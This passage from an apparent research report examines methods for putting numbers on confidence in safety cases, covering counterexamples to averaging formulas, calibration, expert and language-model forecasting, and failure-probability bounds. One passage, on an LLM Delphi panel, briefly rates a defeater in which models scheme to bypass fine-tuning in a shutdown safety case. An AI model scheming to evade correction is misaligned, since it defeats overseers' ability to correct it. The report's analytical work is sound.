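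The score also treats defeaters as independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that one defeater may make another more likely, a single test may resolve both, or fixing one may make the other irrelevant. For example, an unannounced exercise that began with a simulated attack could test both the monitoring and the staff.

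## Do the calculations give believable results, and do engineers trust them?

A formula can look reasonable and still give an absurd answer, as when the score for ranking defeaters ranked a wrong date on a report above two serious doubts. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, looked for such failures in published methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they got implausible results from nine of the ten methods they could test, and found hardly any evidence that the methods work. A journal version followed in 2017. Bloomfield and Rushby replied to the main counterexamples in December 2025, when they published their new formulas.

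### How the NASA study worked

Graydon and Holloway collected twelve methods from fifteen papers, which they found through database searches, references and the work of particular researchers. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one uses a weighted average. The sample wasn't systematic, so we can't infer from their results what share of all such methods would fail.

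For each method, they first tried to reproduce the example in the original paper, to check that they understood the method. They managed this for ten methods. They then tried to change the example until the method gave a result that nobody should believe, and succeeded for nine. Where possible they kept the original weights and rules, so that a method's inventors couldn't easily claim it had been misused. The inventors could still claim this in some cases, because someone who gave equal weights to two hazards in a small example might not do the same for twenty-one.

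Some methods fail because they don't ask for the information they need. One includes a questionnaire about the hazard log, the developers' list of known hazards. It asks whether there is information on the competence of the people involved, but not whether they are competent, so two engineers with long records of incompetence could earn top marks. Another method considers how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, but paired them differently. In one, the most frequent failure was also the most severe, which made that system about a million times as risky as the other, yet the method gave both the same result.

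A counterexample shows that a method can fail but doesn't show how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might be accurate in most ordinary cases, but argue that its supporters have to show this with experiments or historical records, not just a worked example with a plausible answer.

### One weak claim among many strong ones

A method by Ayoub and colleagues scores how well the evidence supports each claim, then averages the scores over the hazards. In Graydon and Holloway's example, a system has 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that developers have eliminated the first 20, and each of these scores 0.800. The last hazard scores 0.815, so the average is 0.801.

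Suppose someone then discovers that the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to. The score for that hazard drops to 0.05, but the average drops only to 0.765. The argument still passes, even though almost nothing supports the claim that the hazard is under control.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own formulas are also insensitive to one weak subclaim among many. If nineteen subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, their simple average is 90.5%. They reply that nobody using Assurance 2.0 would reach this calculation, because reviewers first have to judge whether every claim is true and would surely reject one that deserves 5% confidence.

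This reply relies entirely on people having already found the fault. It is a good defence of Assurance 2.0 as a whole, but not of the formula. It also works less well for a subclaim that reviewers accept with some hesitation. If the weak subclaim had 60% confidence instead of 5%, it might pass the logical check, and the average would be about 93%, compared with 95% if all twenty were equally strong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning probabilities helps assessors notice such claims. That is true for someone who reads the individual figures, but an executive who sees only the overall figure would notice very little. They also suggest using the product rule as an extra warning, and here the product would fall from 36% to 23%.

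A better answer is that an average is the wrong formula for a claim that *all* the hazards are under control. Confidence in that claim can't exceed the 5% confidence in its weakest subclaim. An assessor who chose the right formula would see the problem without the logical check.

Multiplying can produce a confidence level that seems too low. Graydon and Holloway tested Cyra and Górski's method, which uses multiplication for arguments of this kind, on an example with twenty hazards. The assessor is certain that four hazards are under control, has "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The method gives "very low" confidence that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is a problem and say such results are why they stopped recommending the product rule for general use. But the result isn't obviously wrong, because small independent doubts about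 twenty necessary claims do add up to a large one.

### Splitting one subclaim into ten

Developers have some freedom in how they divide up hazards. They might list engine fires and cabin fires separately, or list "fire" once. Graydon and Holloway show that this choice can change the result even if the system and the evidence stay the same.

Yamamoto's method scores claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"). In one example, nine hazards have perfect scores. The tenth scores −1, because the only evidence is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks the hazard probably isn't under control. The system as a whole scores 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". If the developers describe the first nine hazards as one broad hazard, the score falls to 1.25, which rounds to "satisfied".

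Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem in probabilities. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence have an average of 72.5%. If the developers replace the first with ten smaller subclaims, also at 95% each, the average becomes

(10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived. They say an argument suited to averaging divides naturally into parts, so the choice of parts is unlikely to be arbitrary. They also argue that confidence in the smaller subclaims would be lower. For example, if developers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part contains fewer tests and so justifies less confidence than the whole.

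The second point is right about test campaigns. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each part would have to fall to about 75%, which is possible if each part has only a tenth of the tests. But Graydon and Holloway divide the hazards rather than the evidence. If a broad hazard is under control, every narrower hazard within it is too, so confidence in each narrower claim should be at least as high as confidence in the broad one. The reply therefore fails for the kind of example that prompted it.

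The solution is to give the ten smaller subclaims the same total weight as the one they replace. Each would then have a weight of 5%, and the average would stay at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average already allows this if assessors base the weights on each hazard's share of the risk. Graydon and Holloway also considered weights, but noted that the papers they studied gave no advice on choosing them beyond examples that weighted all hazards equally.

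The logical check might stop this example, since few reviewers would accept a claim that is as likely to be false as true, but it wouldn't prevent the general problem. If the weaker subclaim had 80% confidence, splitting the stronger one would still raise a simple average from 87.5% to 93.6%. A developer could do this on purpose, just as they could pad a list of defeaters.

### A hazard list that nobody trusts

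The third counterexample concerns a small Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. The argument is that a system is safe because the developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Confidence that they have eliminated both is 90%. The argument also depends on whether A and B are the only important hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed confidence in the completeness of this list and left everything else alone. The last column shows what happens if an assessor multiplies the two figures instead, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend:

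| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues | Confidence in safety, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

(Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the lowest value as 0.01%, for which they calculate 0.009%.)

Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The network's results all fit the formula

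confidence in safety = 90% × [1 − 0.04 × (1 − c)],

where c is confidence in the list. Even a worthless list can therefore lower the result by only 3.6 percentage points. This limit comes from the table of conditional probabilities that Zhao and colleagues put into the network, which they themselves describe as "very arbitrary".

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would reject the argument with the worthless list before calculating anything. They also point out that their method treats the list's completeness as a side-claim, and that multiplying by confidence in this side-claim gives sensible values. This is the strongest of their three replies, because the calculation shows the problem even if reviewers miss it.

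The 0.09% is hard to believe for a different reason. It would mean the assessor is almost certain that the system is *unsafe*, but losing confidence in the hazard list doesn't justify that by itself. Multiplying gives only a lower bound, because it leaves out the chance that the system is safe despite an incomplete list. That is enough to reject the system but not to estimate how likely it is to be safe.

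### What practitioners use, and what they think of numbers

Very few engineers seem to use quantitative methods, although they could use a flawed one successfully if they knew its weaknesses. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases and similar arguments. All 19 relied on reviewing the case, twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists, but only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

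Thirteen of the 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and the views of the other three were unclear. In Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, practitioners doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that the results would be trustworthy. The interviewees also described obstacles to assessing confidence in general. Nine mentioned subjectivity and ten mentioned the difficulty of interpreting results.

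The NASA study gives some reasons to take these concerns seriously. Graydon and Holloway point out that few of the papers explain how to use the final figure in a decision. A reader told that confidence is 80% can't tell whether that is too low, just enough or more than enough to put the system into service. They found no trustworthy source for the numbers assessors have to supply, such as how strongly a given kind of test supports a given kind of claim. Some methods also take a lot of work. One requires at least 51 extra boxes of argument for each piece of evidence, and a large safety case might cite thousands of pieces.

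Still, the interviews are weak evidence about whether the methods work. The researchers interviewed people they could easily reach, most of whom had never used a quantitative method on a real system. Opinions can also depend on the setting. In an earlier survey, Nair and colleagues presented their own method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway object that the experts may have wanted to please the researchers, and that nobody knew whether they could judge the method's accuracy. Nor do we know whether the thirteen sceptics in the interviews could judge the accuracy of quantitative methods.

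Diemert developed Certus, a method that expresses confidence in words, partly to meet needs that practitioners described. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that engineers will be less suspicious of simple calculations that supplement reviews instead of replacing them. Barrett and colleagues found that putting numbers on confidence is hard, but that trying to do it can improve a safety case. If that is the main benefit, engineers could do the calculations without relying on the final number.

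### Do different assessors reach the same figure?

Graydon and Holloway propose testing any method by giving several suitable people the same argument and seeing whether they get similar results. If they don't, the method isn't measuring confidence in the argument. Passing wouldn't prove much by itself, since a method that always produced "medium" would also pass.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for confidence figures in safety cases. The nearest is by Cyra and Górski, who divided 31 master's students into three groups and asked each student to assess five simple arguments. The students' answers differed from the method's results by about as much as they changed when students assessed the same conclusion twice. Depending on the type of argument, the typical difference from the method was between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on the verbal scale, and the typical change between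 repeated assessments was between 0.62 and 1.03 steps.

This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to test it, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They also didn't report how closely the students agreed with one another. Graydon and Holloway note that the students may all have been wrong.

Studies of similar tasks suggest that assessors would agree only roughly. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls for AI systems from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%, though two people choosing scores at random would be within one level about 63% of the time. The assessors disagreed most when documents described a safeguard but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. Safety cases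 often have this problem too. The shutdown protocol, for example, specifies what staff should do in an emergency but doesn't show whether they will do it.

In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, an older study of software development, two independent assessors rated 15 processes using the same evidence. For six of the processes, their agreement was below the study's minimum standard. In three of those six, the cause was systematic bias by either the organisation's own assessor or the external one. If the same happened with safety cases, a developer's confidence figure might be consistently higher than an outsider's.

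Small disagreements can also grow as assessors combine their figures. In the shutdown example, multiplying confidence in detection, revision and removal gave 21.8%. An assessor who rated each ten percentage points higher would get 35%, while one who rated each ten points lower would get 12%. Their results would differ by a factor of almost three, even if they agreed on the structure of the argument and the formula.

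In practice, they might not agree on those either. Graydon and Holloway therefore propose a second test, in which people build their own arguments for the same system and calculate confidence. If acceptable arguments for one system give very different figures, the method is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. The hazard-splitting example suggests methods based on simple averages would fail this test.

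### Has anyone compared the figures with what happened?

The most important test that Graydon and Holloway propose is whether systems with higher confidence figures have fewer accidents and incidents. None of the twelve methods had passed such a test by 2016, and nobody seems to have published one since. Bloomfield and Rushby instead support their newer formulas with mathematical arguments and small examples. Diemert evaluated Certus, another newer method, through a case study and analyses of properties such as its sensitivity to changes in the inputs and its ability to handle large arguments.

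Such a test would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. A researcher would need many safety cases, each with a confidence figure recorded before the system went into use, and reliable information about what happened to each system afterwards.

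## What would show that a confidence figure is calibrated?

A researcher who obtained those safety cases, their confidence figures and the outcomes would still have to compare percentages with claims that are either true or false. Forecasters have good methods for this, but it is much harder to find enough safety claims whose truth anyone can establish.

### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

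In symbols, an assessor is calibrated if, for every figure p they use,

P(claim is true | stated confidence is p) = p.

Calibration describes a set of claims rather than a single one. If a claim held with 95% confidence turns out to be false, the assessor may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in twenty such claims should be false.

Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose 80% of a company's safety claims are true. An assessor who gives every claim 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell the company which claims to worry about. An assessor who gives 70% to every true claim and 30% to every false one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because their 70% claims are always true.

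Coherence means that the figures obey the laws of probability. If an assessor is 99% sure that staff will meet the shutdown deadline and 1% sure that they will miss it, those figures are coherent even when staff miss it every time. Checking coherence requires only the figures, but checking calibration or discrimination also requires outcomes.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. For N claims with stated confidences pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 if true, 0 if false), it is the average squared error:

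Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²]

Lower is better. A perfect assessor scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are three assessors judging the same ten claims, eight of which are true:

| Assessor | Stated confidence | Brier score | Average gap between stated confidence and share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 points |
| B | 70% for the eight true claims, 30% for the two false ones | 0.09 | 30 points |
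| C | 95% for all ten | 0.18 | 15 points |

B has the best score and the worst calibration. C scores only slightly worse than A, although C gives each claim a 5% chance of being false and 20% of them are false. An executive who requires 95% confidence to deploy would accept all ten of C's claims, including the two false ones, and none of B's.

Calibration needs to be measured separately from accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) sorts forecasts into ten bands by stated probability, compares the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps. The paper tests language models with search tools on 287 questions about real events. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.18 and 0.17, but their calibration errors were 11.0 and 5.8 percentage points.

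A low Brier score can also be poor evidence of an assessor's skill if nearly all the claims are true. If 99% of them are, an assessor who gives every claim a 99% probability scores 0.0099 without reading any of them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast that uses only the base rate, and safety assessors should be compared with one too.

### Why safety claims are hard to score

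We may never be able to settle a top claim such as "the system is acceptably safe", because people can disagree about what is acceptable even after an accident. Putting a probability in the claim makes it clearer but no easier to check. Suppose the claim is that the chance of serious harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. We would expect three months without serious harm whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

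Systems also differ, so a researcher has to decide which claims to group together when checking calibration. How often claims about last year's chatbots proved true may be a poor guide to how often claims about this year's autonomous agents will. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that AI alignment lacks the base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make a numerical target meaningful in aviation.

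Decisions based on confidence figures affect which outcomes people observe. If a developer deploys only systems rated 95% or higher, nobody learns how many of the systems rated 70% would have been safe. When a deployed system fails, the developer usually changes both the system and its safety case, so the new claims have no track record. And if staff notice a problem early and withdraw the system, they may never find out whether the safety case's top claim was true.

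### How many settled claims would it take?

Suppose an assessor has a record of n independent claims, all of which turned out to be true. If only 99% of such claims are true in the long run, the chance of a perfect record is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n > log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

so it takes 299 claims, none of them false, to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such claims are true. (Here "95% confidence" describes the statistical test, not anyone's belief in a safety claim.) One false claim raises the requirement to 473. Other targets need different numbers:

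| Share of claims that should be true | Settled claims needed, with none false |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.3% | 427 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The third row is the confidence that Barrett and colleagues needed in each of seven components to be 95% confident in the seven-day shutdown claim. Few developers could produce 427 settled claims of that kind.

Claims from the same developer are rarely independent, because they rely on the same staff and test methods. Suppose 30 developers supply ten claims each, and the outcomes of claims from the same developer have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 claims then provide about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81 independent ones.

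Severe overconfidence is much easier to detect. If an assessor's 95% confidence claims are true only 70% of the time, a sample of 20 independent claims has about an 89% chance of containing four or more false ones, compared with less than 2% for a calibrated assessor. A small study could therefore identify assessors who shouldn't be trusted, even though it couldn't confirm that anyone's 99% confidence claims are true 99% of the time.

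### Calibrated subclaims, uncalibrated top claim

Subclaims are easier to settle than top claims, but an assessor who is well calibrated on subclaims may not be well calibrated on the claims they support. Suppose an assessor assigns 90% confidence to a set of subclaims, 90% of them are true, and each parent claim requires three of them to be true. About 73% of the parent claims will be true if the subclaims fail independently, but the share could be anywhere from 70% to 90% if they don't. The assessor's record on individual subclaims would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether multiplying their probabilities was justified.

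A missing defeater can cause a similar error. If one argument in ten has an unlisted flaw that makes the parent claim false, and such flaws are independent of the subclaims, the parent claim's probability falls from 73% to 66%. Researchers therefore need to score some parent claims directly. In the shutdown example, a developer could simulate a novel attack without warning and check whether the system is offline within seven days.

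### How well calibrated are experts?

Most confidence figures come from expert judgement, but *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a research review, reports that "study after study" has found experts overconfident.

The largest body of evidence comes from the Classical Model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts answer test questions from their own field, to which the analysts know or will soon learn the answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and about half will fall below the 50th. The method scores how well the answers fit this pattern and how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could capture nearly every true value by giving very wide ranges. Experts with better scores get more weight on the questions the analysts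 need answered.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level. An expert can fail without being overconfident if their estimates are too high or too low.

Cooke and colleagues tested the weights by setting them on 80% of the questions in each study and scoring the weighted panels on the rest. These panels got better overall scores than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. Someone who wants only calibration may do just as well by giving all the experts equal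 weight.

How the analyst combines the answers also matters. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which preserves the disagreement. Cooke (2025) also found, in *Wisdom or Madness*, that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

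For the shutdown example, an analyst could ask assessors how many hours it would take to switch the system off, and use the durations of past drills and outages as test questions. The analyst would need a reasonable number of test questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models answering exam questions, and accuracy rose from 85.85% with five test questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. Several questions about the same drill also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

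#### Space shuttles and nuclear reactors

A few historical estimates concern the rare disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. By the end of the programme, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

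This is strong evidence against the managers' figure but doesn't show that the engineers were well calibrated. Two losses are consistent with a loss rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 20 flights to 1 in 550. Feynman also collected the estimates after the first loss, which may have influenced the engineers, and NASA changed the shuttle between the two accidents.

A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, that would produce fewer than one meltdown on average, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had severely damaged five reactor cores. However, the study examined two American reactors, very different from Chernobyl's, and a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima.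 People also remember the shuttle and reactor estimates partly because disasters followed, so we can't use them to judge how accurate safety estimates usually are.

### A Delphi panel of language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so in early 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini playing 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers changed less between rounds got more weight.

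As a test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The questions had been settled, but they had opened after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd on these questions, largely because it gave less extreme probabilities. This is a good result for a small model that couldn't look anything up, but less extreme forecasts can improve calibration without improving discrimination.

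Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely various defeaters were to be correct. The defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a system down averaged 67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. Among the other defeaters, cyber risks outpacing monitoring received 71% and models scheming to bypass fine-tuning received 19%.

The small spread shows that the answers are repeatable, but they could still be wrong. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters figures between 62% and 73%, so it did little to distinguish between them. It's also hard to say what outcome would show whether the 67% was right, because developers might have such incentives and still shut the system down. The weights increase with consistency, whereas Cooke's increase with accuracy on test questions.

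### How well do language models forecast now?

Models have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. The best system combined several models with automated searches for recent information.

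The human forecasts date from 2024, however, and the institute compares them with newer AI forecasts by statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this tests newer AI forecasts against a fixed set of old human ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

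A Metaculus tournament avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast during the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

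These contests measure overall accuracy, so near-parity doesn't establish that events a model rates 95% likely happen about 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured calibration and found that access to search improved it for seven of the eight models they tested both with and without search. But on about a quarter of their questions, the models' average Brier score was still worse than a constant 50% forecast would get. In some of these cases, models used correct evidence about the wrong event because it was on the same topic as the question.

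### Does forecasting skill carry over to safety claims?

Public forecasting questions cover topics like elections and economic statistics, which have long histories and clear outcomes. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted whether human forecasters' skill would transfer to new, highly technical questions about AI risk, which forecasting benchmarks had not yet targeted. There is some evidence that human forecasters' skill does transfer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and superforecasters did about as well overall as specialists in risks such as AI and pandemics.

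#### Rare events

Safety claims often depend on rare failures, which ordinary forecasting contests seldom test. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds instead. They paused a city-building game, gave the models a report on the city and asked about disasters and other events in the following years. They continued the game 1,000 times with different random numbers to estimate the true probability of each event.

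On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Overestimating the probability of failures would make a developer too cautious, which is better than not being cautious enough, but a model that forecasts 5% for everything can't help anyone distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

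The result probably makes the models look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues ran them at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and selected the questions because the true probabilities were low. Even a well-calibrated forecaster with imperfect information would give estimates that were too high on average for such questions, just as a good weather forecaster's chances of rain look too high if we examine only the days that stayed dry.

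The models underestimated some extremes as well. In a strategy game, they gave ranges for quantities 150 turns ahead. The outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, but it should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts based on historical US measles data. An assessor with this fault would underestimate how quickly a problem could grow.

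#### Questions closer to AI safety

Lorenz and Fritz (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026) tested simulated experts on questions that resemble part of a cyber-misuse safety case. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked a panel of these experts to estimate it from other agents' results. On three benchmarks, panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five percentage points on average. Their calibration errors, which compare average estimates with average success rates, ranged from 1.6 to 4.1 points.

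The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges panellists considered plausible contained the true success rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the calibration error was largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, because a developer releasing its most capable model yet is in the same situation.

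Many questions in a safety case, such as how likely criminals are to succeed with a model's help, have no observable answer. Lorenz and Fritz propose two tests that any reliable estimator of such answers must pass. It should be calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and relevant evidence should move its estimates in the right direction. Failing either test is a good reason to reject an estimator's answer, but an estimator that passes both can still be wrong.

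Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of calibration because the experts may be wrong too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human estimates on average. But in another study that Lorenz and Fritz examined, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same questions.

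Agreement within a simulated panel is even weaker evidence of calibration. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model different expert roles, discussion reduced the average difference between roles from 2.4 points to 0.5. The difference between two models playing the same role fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. A developer who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is would therefore learn more by comparing different models than by adding copies of the same one.

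### Studies that could test safety assessors

#### Scoring the subclaims that get settled

Developers could start by recording a confidence figure for every subclaim that will soon be settled. Before an unannounced drill, for example, each assessor would write down how likely staff are to take the system offline within a day. The record would need a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, and someone other than the developer should apply the rule. Independent checking may require a change in practice, since Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers in a pilot and found none that cited independent verification of its main claim.

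If several developers pooled their results, they could detect serious overconfidence within a year or two. They should report results separately for different kinds of claim, because an assessor who predicts test results well may be poor at predicting how executives behave. They would also need to include the claims that failed, since a developer that published only its successes could easily reach 299 out of 299.

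The main weakness of this design is that quickly settled claims may be easier to judge than the ones that matter most. Researchers could partly check this by comparing calibration on claims that take a week, a month and a year to settle. If calibration is much worse on the slower claims, they should not extrapolate from the quick ones to the top claim.

#### Planting known flaws

Researchers could also prepare pairs of safety cases, one sound and one with a serious flaw, and ask assessors how confident they are that each case is sound. In the shutdown example, the flawed case might replace the drill record with one from an older version of the system. The researchers would then know the correct answer for every case without waiting for an accident.

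Such a trial would be better at measuring discrimination than calibration, because the right confidence figure depends on how common flaws are. Suppose half the cases in the trial are flawed and an assessor is correctly 90% confident that one of them is sound. If only 5% of real cases had such flaws, the same evidence would justify 99.4% confidence. Researchers would have to tell assessors the proportion of flawed cases, or estimate how common flaws are in practice before applying the results. The trial would also test only the kinds of flaw that the researchers had thought to plant.

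#### Back-testing old safety cases

Researchers could include flaws that nobody planted by giving assessors old safety cases and comparing the assessors' confidence with the systems' incident records. They should select the cases before looking at those records. If they started from famous accidents, the sample would contain far too many failed systems, and a well-calibrated assessor would appear overconfident.

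They would also have to hide the outcomes. Many safety engineers would recognise the Nimrod case, and a language model may have been trained on the accident report. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that leaked information is a common problem when researchers test models on questions already settled. Wang and colleagues reduce it by choosing events after the models' training data ends and screening web pages for later information. Researchers usually can't take the first precaution with old safety cases, so they would need to remove names and other identifying details or use confidential cases that were never online.

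A clean incident record would not prove a system's top claim, especially if the system had seen little use. Back-tests would work best for claims about fairly common failures that operators have to report. For rarer failures, researchers could run a simulation thousands of times, as Lee and colleagues did, and compare assessors' figures with the results. They would then need evidence that the simulation fails in the same ways as the real system and about as often.

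## What does confidence in an argument imply about the chance of failure?

Even with perfectly calibrated confidence figures, an executive would still have to calculate how likely a system is to fail the next time someone relies on it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to work. The 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't account for the 5% chance that the claim is false, and neither figure gives the failure rate in that case.

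### Why doubt swamps a strong claim

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive an upper limit on the chance of failure from just these two figures. Let y be the failure probability stated in the claim, and x the assessor's doubt about the claim. If the claim is true, the system fails with probability y at most. If it is false, the assessor has said nothing about how bad the system is, so it might fail every time. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is therefore at most

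(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, this gives

0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.050095,

or about 0.0501. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. If the developers strengthened the claim to 1 in a billion and confidence stayed at 95%, the limit would fall only to 0.05. If they kept the original claim and reduced the doubt to 1%, it would fall to about 0.0101.

Bishop and colleagues tested some reasoning from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler second system. At one stage, people seemed to argue that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could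 safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value. By the formula above, that requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, and "reasonably confident" falls well short. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed did support the figure of 1 in 1,000.

### The chain of confidence

A system rarely fails every time just because a claim about it is false. If an assessor can say something about how bad it might be, they can use a more general formula:

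R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here R is the overall chance of failure, P(ok) is the probability that the claim is right, and R(ok) and R(not ok) are the chances of failure if it is right and if it is wrong. Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, calls this a "chain of confidence". Setting R(not ok) to 1 gives the limit in the previous section.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) applies the same reasoning to new airliners. Suppose 90% of certified models meet the certified figure of at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger who knows only that a new model has been certified then faces an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the model is one of the 10%.

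*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the formula to global catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

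If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that with ordinary probabilities, a flaw can just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

#### Estimating the last term

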